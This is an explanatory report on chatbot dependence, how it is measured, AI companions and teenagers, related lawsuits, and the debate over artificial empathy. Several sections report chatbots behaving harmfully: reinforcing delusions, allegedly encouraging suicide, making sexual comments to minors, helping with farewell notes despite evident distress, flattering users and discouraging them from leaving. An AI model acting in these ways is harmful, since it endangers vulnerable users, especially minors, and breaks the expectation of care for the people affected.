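Psychologists usually identify a behavioural addiction, such as compulsive gambling, by six signs. The activity takes over a person's thoughts (salience), and they use it to change their mood. They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It damages other parts of their life (conflict), and they go back to it after giving it up (relapse).

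Suppose that Ruth and Tom have made up, but a year later she still talks to her chatbot for two hours most nights.

| Sign | What Ruth does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thinks at work about what she will tell it | People do the same with a close friend |
| Mood change | Opens the app whenever she feels low | She used to ring her sister for the same reason |
| Tolerance | Needs two hours, when 20 minutes used to be enough | Friends also spend more time together as they get closer |
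| Withdrawal | Gets irritable when the service is down | So does an accountant whose spreadsheet program crashes |
| Conflict | Sleeps five hours and has twice been late for work | A friend in a crisis can cost her sleep too, for a while |
| Relapse | Has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it within a week | She may have needed it for work |

The first four signs reveal little about Ruth, because they fit almost anyone with a close friend or a tool they depend on. Conflict and relapse are more informative, but their meaning depends on the details. If she reinstalled the app to finish a report, she only changed her mind about a tool. It is more worrying if she keeps typing at one in the morning even though she wants to go to bed and knows how badly the last late night affected her.

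Hours of use alone can't show whether someone is addicted. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in how someone handles their emotions. Worrying about one's use doesn't establish addiction either. Newsday interviewed Scott Criqui, a human resources executive who uses AI as a "thought partner" for career decisions and wonders whether he is isolating himself. He has had to remind himself that he can talk to other people, but someone who had lost control would need more than a reminder.

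The comparison with friendship is limited because a chatbot never ends the conversation, whereas Ruth's sister would have gone to bed at eleven. Some companion apps also discourage users from leaving.

### How questionnaires can overcount

Researchers generally measure problematic AI use by rewording the criteria for another addiction and asking people how far they agree with each statement. For example, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder. Its 11 statements cover things like preoccupation with ChatGPT, lost sleep, hiding one's use and turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*). People with high scores also tend to be more depressed and distressed, so the scale probably measures more than enthusiasm. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, or that these people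 can't stop.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and more than half used college or university students. For their questionnaires, the studies borrowed from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones and computers, and one took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

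The reviewers object that most of these scales are based on the untested assumption that problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming. Some scales also combine different things in one score. One study asked people whether they agreed with "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which suggests lost control. It also included "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", but someone could agree with the last statement just because ChatGPT is useful.

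For example, suppose a scale has ten statements, five about liking the chatbot and five about losing control, each rated from 1 to 5. A contented user might give 5 to every statement about liking it and 1 to every statement about losing control. A miserable user who can't stop might give the opposite answers. Both would average 3, the midpoint.

Many studies don't measure what they set out to measure. Dagnino and colleagues classified six studies as being about emotional dependence, but found that only one mainly measured it, while four measured addiction or compulsive use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may also confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, meaning reliance on a tool to get things done. For example, someone who is irritable because the service is down may only be worried about an unfinished report.

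Even an accurate questionnaire overcounts a rare problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users have lost control, and that a questionnaire identifies nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of them by mistake. A researcher who counted everyone flagged as addicted would report a rate of 6%, when the true rate was 1%.

### What the critical review found

Onour Impram and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with social robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The researchers concluded that people's involvement with these systems varies widely and doesn't follow a single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

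Impram and Szabo's team used strict definitions. They counted chatbot use as problematic only if people lost control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continued despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance was not enough. For attachment, they looked for the same four signs that De Freitas believes users of AI companions show.

The reviewers disagree with De Freitas partly about how much evidence is enough. According to Harvard, one study that De Freitas cites for users' wish to stay close to their companions covered just 14 Replika users. Interviews with so few people can show that some behave as if attached, but not that this is typical. The reviewers' caution seems right for addiction. It is harder to justify for attachment, because the grief of users who lost their Replikas or GPT-4o looks a lot like distress at separation.

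The review also has weaknesses. The records of the original search had not survived, so the team checked each study against published records, dropping two sources and adding one it had overlooked. The final list is not exhaustive, and it mixes physical robots and scripted chatbots with modern systems, though the team tried to analyze them separately. Most importantly, the failure of 12 studies to show addiction doesn't rule it out.

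Yan (2026) also found the evidence weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan identified 22 publications with original data on dependence and related subjects, and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so someone else might have graded them differently.

### Who reports problems a year later?

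Most studies measure problematic use and its possible causes at the same time. Suh and colleagues instead asked 114 American adults in August 2024 how much they used AI to escape from problems, find company, have fun or get practical things done, then measured problematic use a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use later. Those who had given any sign of using AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who had given none.

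What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. People who wanted company from AI later reported more problems, and the researchers estimated that using it for emotional purposes, such as managing their feelings, accounted for 77% of that link. In a separate calculation, frequency of use accounted for 22%. Emotional use also explained most of the link between practical motives and later problems. This fits Shi and colleagues' account of users who come for help with a task and end up confiding in the AI.

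But part of this result may come from overlap between the questions. The problematic-use scale counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a warning sign, and the measure of emotional use covers using AI to manage feelings. Anyone who uses AI this way will tend to score higher on both. The researchers also measured both in the same survey, so they can't tell whether emotional use or problematic use came first.

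Few participants had anything resembling an addiction. The average score was 1.62, nearly a quarter disagreed with every statement, and only seven (6%) scored above the midpoint. In an experiment a year earlier, some of the same people had talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. A year later, their problematic use did not differ significantly from that of people who had used AI as usual.

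However, the survey may have missed some serious cases. Suh and colleagues left out the scale's statements closest to withdrawal and relapse (feeling anxious or irritable without access, and failing to cut down) because another questionnaire in the survey overlapped with them. The 35 people who did not return were also more impulsive than those who did, and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition (74% compared with 47%).

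### People who try to stop

A survey of 114 ordinary users is unlikely to include many people with severe problems, so other researchers have looked for such people online. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums. Some users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts and crowded out other activities. Others wrote that they had tried to quit and failed. The researchers connect this to the "AI genie" phenomenon, their term for users getting exactly what they want with almost no effort.

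These accounts matter because they include relapse, which is harder to explain as friendship or usefulness. They can't show how common the problem is, since people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post about addiction. But these users may be right that they can't stop, even without a diagnosis.

Chat logs contain much less evidence of compulsion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which need not be a problem. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. The researchers listed 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, 35 harms, then looked for both in 114 chat histories from adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that consisted of role-play.

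They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63% of the histories, but evidence of harm in only 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. Neither is compulsive or exclusive, so the 63% is easy to misread as a rate of addiction. In five histories the user expressed no need to talk to other people, and in one the user returned compulsively.

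The few intense relationships stood out, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that the researchers linked to overreliance. One person treated the AI's apparent indifference as a threat to their bond, writing that the AI no longer seemed to care whether they came around.

But compulsion is hard to detect in logs. Of the 63 people whose histories had usable dates, half had histories that covered a few hours at most, too short to show someone quitting and coming back. Even a complete log would show that Ruth was late for work only if she mentioned it.

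Replika also seems less habit-forming than stories of addiction suggest. In a follow-up to their three-week experiment, Guingrich and Graziano found that word games formed stronger habits than Replika did. A strong habit is not an addiction, however, and the researchers told participants which product to use, so the result may not apply to people who seek out a companion. But it is evidence against the idea that companion apps are addictive for almost anyone who tries them.

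### How many people are affected?

The largest estimate of emotional reliance comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that small percentage represented a lot of people:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

OpenAI was looking for people whose attachment seemed to come at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to the sign of addiction that researchers call conflict. But it could only go by what people typed, so it would miss someone who never mentions such harm and might include someone who is merely affectionate. A weekly figure also leaves out people who show these signs only in other weeks.

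Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were handing over their judgement. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorting their value judgements in one in 2,100, and of leading them to act against their own values in one in 6,000. Some users had sent a romantic interest or relative messages that Claude drafted, and later regretted it.

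These figures are shares of conversations, not people, and Anthropic mostly measured the potential for harm rather than confirmed harm. If the conversations with the most serious risk to users' actions were spread evenly among users, about 5% of people who had 300 conversations a year would have at least one such conversation that year. If a few vulnerable people account for most of these conversations, the percentage would be much lower.

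Handing over one's judgement is also different from addiction. Ruth could consult a chatbot once a month and follow all its advice about Tom, or talk to it every night and ignore what it advises. Limiting her time with the chatbot would help only with the second habit, although the first could do more damage to her relationship with Tom.

### Delusions and deaths

A few adults have developed delusions, or become more convinced of ones they already had, during long conversations with chatbots, a pattern often called "AI psychosis". *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports that some of these people ended up in psychiatric hospitals, and that lawsuits allege chatbots validated delusional thinking and isolated users from support. It describes systematic research on the subject as sparse.

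In one of the best-known cases, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2025. His father has sued Google, alleging that Gavalas had developed a romantic relationship with its Gemini chatbot and that the chatbot suggested the two could meet if he killed himself. Newsday reports that Google has denied responsibility.

The father's claims about what Gemini wrote and its part in his son's death are allegations, not research findings. Families in several lawsuits also allege that AI companies designed their products to be compelling or addictive without enough regard for safety. A court could hold a company liable without deciding whether chatbot addiction is a disorder, because a single dangerous reply can harm someone who isn't addicted.

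A team from City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots for such replies by simulating vulnerable users. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions and encouraged harmful actions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer responses, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026).

In 2026, the nonprofit Transluce ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. In some replies, the model urged the user to seek support and then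 supplied the material anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic. Tests with simulated users still can't show how many people become ill, because they only measure how models respond. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT, so it can't show how many become ill either.

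Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest that behavioural addiction and psychosis may be connected. They think compulsive involvement with a chatbot could interact with an existing vulnerability and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot all night could lose sleep and see fewer people who might question a false belief. But the article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, and the order of events could be the reverse, since mania can keep people awake and talking all night.

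## What is known about young users?

Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried something that counts as an AI companion, but only about one in eight has used a chatbot for emotional support. Those who do tend to be lonelier and more distressed than other teenagers. Some psychologists fear that chatbots will deprive teenagers of practice dealing with people, but researchers have barely begun to test this in anyone under 18.

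### Why one survey finds 72% and another 12%

The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy organisation focused on children and technology. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

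The surveys counted different things. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are digital friends or characters they can talk to whenever they want, and that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used that way. A teenager who had only once chatted about hobbies or role-played with a character from a favourite show counted as a user. Pew asked about specific purposes. When Robb and Mann did the same, 12% of teenagers said they used companions for emotional or mental health support, matching Pew's figure.

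The 72% figure may still be too high. Pew found that only 64% of American teenagers use chatbots at all, and a companion is a kind of chatbot. Some of the difference could come from teenagers who tried a companion and stopped, but some may come from teenagers who counted things that Pew's respondents did not.

Other surveys fall between these figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. About 32% of them (37% of those who used AI) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, but only about 11% did so at least once a week. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The share was higher among those aged 18 to 21, so it must be below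 19.2% among minors.

In Canada, a study of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 found that 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. In Denmark, Herbener and Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 high schools. Dolan (2025), in *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, reports that 234 of them (14.6%) described having a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. But most of these conversations were practical, such as help with schoolwork, and only 39 students (2.4% of those surveyed) had talked to a chatbot for company or emotional support.

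| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13–17, US | Has ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17, US | Has ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| University of Ottawa | Grades 4–12, Ontario | Has asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
| RAND | Ages 12–21, US | Has asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
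| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17, US | Has used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Dolan | High-school students, Denmark | Social or supportive conversation in the past month | 2.4% |

The Danish result suggests that tick-box answers can overstate how many young people treat a chatbot as a friend, though the Danish figure is also low because it covers only one month.

According to Landymore's *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a "Romantic Relationship"*, 19% of high-school students said that they "or a friend" had used chatbots for romantic relationships. This much-repeated figure is misleading when the friends are left out, as in Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), which says that 19% of teenagers have used chatbots this way. If every student had five friends in mind and such romances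 occurred at random, 19% would say yes even if only about 3.5% had had one themselves. In Robb and Mann's survey, 8% said they used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions.

### Why teenagers might be more at risk than adults

Ruth already knows how to make up after a quarrel, even if she wants help with the wording. Suppose her 14-year-old niece, Ella, has fallen out with her best friend over a party. Ella could write to the friend, get a cold answer, try again the next day and learn that she had said something hurtful. Or she could ask a chatbot, read that her feelings are valid and never contact the friend.

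The case for worrying about Ella more than Ruth has five steps:

1. Teenagers learn to read other people, bear rejection and repair quarrels largely by doing so with friends, relatives and first partners.
2. They learn from this practice because other people disagree, take offence and sometimes lose interest.
3. Chatbots rarely do any of these things.
4. Time with a chatbot replaces some of this practice.
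5. Teenagers who miss the practice have more trouble with relationships later.

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and colleagues, including two high-school students, make this argument in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. They call the fourth step relational displacement, and one of their examples is a teenager who uses AI for homework help instead of contacting a classmate. They also warn that teenagers may come to expect from friends and partners the constant validation they get from chatbots. They think this could make young people more vulnerable to rejection and even to dating violence.

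Biology may add to the risk, because the parts of teenagers' brains that govern impulse control and social judgement are still developing. Stanford University (2025) notes that teenagers are more inclined than adults to form intense attachments. AI companions are also easier to get along with than other teenagers. Scientific American points out that they rarely express jealousy of a new girlfriend, but they can't teach a teenager how to cope when a friend drops them for someone else.

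The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Ella has to spend most of the day with other teenagers at school, and 80% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with friends than with AI, while only 6% spent more time with AI. But hours may be the wrong measure, because Ella could see her friends every day and still take every difficult conversation to a chatbot. In the same survey, 33% of users had at least once chosen an AI companion over a person for something important or serious.

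A chatbot can also encourage teenagers to talk to their friends. If it tells Ella to ring her friend and she does, she gets more practice. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. This is the closest evidence that flattery affects other relationships, but all the participants were adults, who had mostly learned social skills before chatbots existed.

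### Who turns to chatbots for support?

The 39 Danish students who used chatbots socially were lonelier and felt less supported than students who used them for practical tasks and students who didn't use them. They tended to start these conversations when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. A sense of friendship with the chatbot did not predict use, so Herbener and Damholdt think the students were coping with bad feelings more than looking for a friend. The comparison is imprecise because the group was so small, and young people interested in chatbots may have been more likely to take part.

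The Ontario study is much larger. By its criteria, 57.7% of students who had turned to AI for emotional support had serious emotional problems, about twice the rate among other students (29.2%). After the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, academic use of AI and how much students felt they mattered to others, the rate among those who had sought support from AI was still 26% higher. So most of the gap reflects other differences between the students, and the rest could arise because students who were already distressed had more reason to ask for help.

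Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, suggests that emotional use of AI may be a sign that a young person needs more human support. But parents who watched only for chatbot use would miss most students with serious emotional problems. By the study's percentages, about two-thirds of these students had never asked a chatbot for this kind of help.

Common Sense Media's census found a similar pattern, but its main comparison covers all AI use, including homework. Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users were also slightly less happy, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

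Only 5% of children would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, 16% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) found that up to half of adolescents used generative AI apps but only a small group used them heavily.

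### A friendly chatbot and a plain one

Kim, Xie and Yang ran one of the few experiments with under-18s (*I am here for you*, 2025). They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talked like a friend, telling the student that it cared and was always there to listen. The other explained that AI doesn't experience feelings and described reactions that many students have to being ignored. Both encouraged the student to talk to the group.

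| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 67% | 53% |
| Plain | 14% | 29% |
| Both equally good | 19% | 18% |

(The percentages leave out 31 adolescents and 19 parents who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure.)

Most adolescents and most parents chose the friendly chatbot, though parents were twice as likely as their children to choose the plain one. On a scale from 1 to 5, adolescents felt emotionally closer to the friendly chatbot (3.62 versus 2.83) and trusted it more (3.95 versus 3.64). Its helpfulness ratings were also higher (4.29 versus 3.88), but Kim and colleagues report that the two seemed similarly helpful because this difference was not significant in their adjusted analysis. It was larger than the significant difference in trust, though, so the adolescents may well have found the friendly chatbot more helpful.

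The researchers also conclude that the friendly style can appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plain style (46.6 versus 51.9) and more anxiety (51.3 versus 44.9), on scales where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10. These differences are sizeable, but an anxiety score of 51.3 is close to average. The roughly 35 adolescents who chose the plain chatbot were the unusual group, because they were calmer than most. The study is therefore better evidence that ordinary 13-year-olds like a friendly chatbot than that troubled ones are drawn to it.

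No participants talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either style leads to reliance. The plain chatbot was also both honest about being a machine and impersonal in tone, and it referred to itself as "it". A chatbot that was warm but frank about having no feelings might have been just as popular. It would be worth testing because it might still comfort users while making them less likely to believe it has feelings.

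### Effects over months

There is little evidence about what happens to minors over time. The Reporter for Kids describes a study of more than 10,000 teenagers in which using a conversational app was associated with higher wellbeing over four months. Clinical psychologists, coaches and engineers had designed the app to improve wellbeing, and it was less humanlike than today's companions, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of Character.AI or ChatGPT. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. The study could test the developmental argument more directly because it will follow both partners.

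Some of the findings that people apply to teenagers come only from college students. First-term university students took part in the experiment in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, and Hu followed students at vocational colleges. A 13-year-old who lives with her parents and has known her classmates for years may have more support than an 18-year-old who has just left home, but less experience telling good advice from bad.

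*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes what long use of AI companions can feel like, based on 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use. Users described comfort and a chance to explore their identity, but also dependence, less contact with people and trouble at school. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Such posts can't show how common these experiences are.

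### What teenagers say they gain

Some teenagers use AI companions to prepare for real conversations, contrary to what the developmental argument predicts. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had used skills in real life that they had practised with AI (45% of girls and 34% of boys). The most common skill was starting conversations (18%), and 11% had used what they practised to apologise or resolve a conflict. These figures may be too high, since only 7% of users gave practising social skills as a reason for using companions, and no one checked whether their conversations went better.

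Practising social skills with AI is more common among those who might need it. In the census, 47% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who found it easy. Such practice could also appeal to autistic teenagers who find conversation hard to predict, but these surveys did not measure whether they benefit from it.

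Ha and colleagues expect the benefits to be greatest for rural, disabled and LGBTQ teenagers and for those who can't easily see a counsellor. A gay teenager in a hostile family, for example, may have good reason to ask a chatbot first. One teenager told the researchers that AI is "cheaper than a therapist". But easier access doesn't mean that a chatbot will help. Among Hu's college students, those with little support from family and friends seemed to gain the least.

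The value of a chatbot also depends on whom a teenager would otherwise ask, and an isolated teenager might have nobody. In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, Figueroa (2026) asked a 15-year-old boy what he would do about health symptoms without a chatbot. "I probably would have asked my mom," he said. "I used to ask her everything."

Privacy is part of the attraction. In RAND's survey, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one, so a parent may not know there is bad advice to correct. In the same group, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers warn that this high rating may reflect flattery by the chatbots.

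### How chatbots respond to minors

Researchers can't ethically put distressed children in front of a chatbot to see what goes wrong, so adults simulate the conversations. Stanford University describes a report in which AI companions encouraged self-harm, trivialised abuse and made sexual comments to minors. Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika found that all three easily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

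General-purpose chatbots did better in some respects but still worried the testers. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports on four months of tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI by Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory. The two organisations advised teenagers not to use the chatbots for emotional support. When a tester claimed to have invented a tool that predicts the future, which a clinician might recognise as a possible sign of psychosis, Gemini called it "incredibly intriguing", according to Dataconomy.

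These tests show what chatbots from 2025 can say, but not how often children see it. In the 2026 census, 17% of children who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of this group had told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, only 39% said that a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support.

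### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She alleged that the chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to his death.

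Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. Newsday reports that he had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over several weeks, including about how to end his life. His parents sued OpenAI, which has denied responsibility in court and says it has since made its chatbots less likely to respond inappropriately. In July 2026 the case was heading for a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026). A trial could examine the full conversations, which outside researchers rarely see, but a verdict about one boy would not show how chatbots affect teenagers in general.

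More cases followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, the attorneys general of eight states sued the company separately. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share long identical passages and echo earlier claims against Meta over social media. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

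### Character.AI's limits and its bankruptcy

Character.AI used to market its chatbots to children as young as 13. Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* that the company disabled chat with its characters for users under 18 in late 2025, after the lawsuits. The change was voluntary, and state attorneys general object that the limits are incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them.

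Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company planned to auction its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The number of minors may be higher, because children can lie about their age when they register.

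A court appointed an independent monitor to review Character.AI's sale of user data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general still opposed the auction, which the company had scheduled for 1 December. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they said the company had promised users never to sell their data, and that the only bidder it had disclosed was set up a day before the company picked it. Teenagers who confided in a character to keep something from their parents had still shared it with the company, whose 2025 terms of service gave it a perpetual, transferable licence to use what they wrote.

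## Can AI make up for missing human support, and who gains?

A chatbot can comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to tonight, but that doesn't mean it can replace human support over the years. Critics argue that relying on AI leads people to rely on it more, and that isolated people will be harmed most. Experiments support some steps of this argument, but the step that worries critics most, the loss of social skill, is still a guess.

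### The technological fix

A technological fix is a technical product offered as the answer to a problem with social causes. The term comes from Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that solving social problems is hard because it means persuading many people to change their behaviour, and that an invention can sometimes make this unnecessary. For example, safer cars would prevent deaths without anyone driving better, and desalination plants would relieve California's water shortages without anyone using less water.

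Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces the idea of the technological fix to a group of technocrats who campaigned between the world wars, before it had that name. Their favourite example was the streetcar, whose passengers often fell from crowded running boards. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped the falls, so engineers built streetcars with no platforms to stand on.

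Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them) and to replace one social problem with another. He thought technology would never replace social engineering, but would buy time. His most extreme example, which Johnston says he disowned, was soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that removes unhappiness "without improving human relations in the usual sense".

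Johnston also describes later criticism by the philosophers Arne Naess, who objected that fixes protect existing ways of life, and Alan Drengson, who objected that they can hide where a problem comes from. Both objections apply to loneliness. Suppose a town's older residents have nobody to talk to in the evening because the last bus leaves at six. A chatbot looks like a solution if the town considers only the lack of conversation, but it does nothing about the bus service and may make that problem easier to ignore.

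AI can best make up for missing support when it supplies exactly what the person lacks. A lonely person lacks relationships with people, and a chatbot provides only part of what those relationships do. AI may be better suited to therapy, because part of what a therapist provides is a technique. Overit and Therabot both did better than no treatment, though that is a weak test.

### The case for artificial empathy

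For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no support at all. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people who used one during a panic attack at two in the morning, or when no friends were awake to call. Some used chatbots in place of therapy that they couldn't afford, get or trust. One in four people with a mental illness reports an unmet need for treatment, according to Mental Health America figures cited in a student poster, *Understanding why Reddit users turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

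Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) add in *In praise of empathic AI* that human empathy has its own faults. People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers, favour their own group, and treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. ChatGPT didn't seem to share these faults when the researchers gave it prompts based on classic empathy experiments. They leave open whether AI can really empathise, and ask whether its expressions of empathy help the people who receive them.

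Those tests were informal, and the last result looks doubtful now. A chatbot may treat ethnic groups alike and still be unfair to Tom, because Cheng and colleagues found that models side with whoever is asking. Inzlicht and colleagues also cite a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions on Reddit, and preferred ChatGPT's for both quality and bedside manner. But the professionals were judging answers meant for other people, and the researchers say that recipients' reactions matter more.

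### The case against it

Inzlicht (2024) explains in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that *In praise of empathic AI* was largely a reply to the Israeli neuroscientist Anat Perry, who wrote *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Inzlicht and colleagues credit her with the point that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them. A chatbot makes no such effort, unlike a sister who gives up sleep to listen to Ruth. This is the same argument about effort that was made about AI-written apologies.

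Help may still be caring when it requires no sacrifice. Ruth's sister, for example, might enjoy the call. What probably matters is that she would answer even if she didn't, which a chatbot can't offer. That doesn't show that a chatbot's comfort is worthless. Inzlicht and colleagues compare users to viewers who become absorbed in a television character without believing that the character exists.

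AI companions don't work for everyone as a substitute for human support. The legal scholar Tan Seow Hon tried one called Danielle and found that it could be a companion to her only if she believed it was human, which she couldn't. In *A fake friend* (2025), she also warns families against withdrawing from elderly relatives because AI keeps them company. The sociologist Sherry Turkle had argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that machines offer an illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship.

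Some of this dispute is about what "empathy" means. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out that the word can mean understanding, sharing a feeling, compassion, validation or helping someone feel heard. A chatbot can be very good at helping someone feel heard without feeling what they feel, so Inzlicht and Perry can both be largely right.

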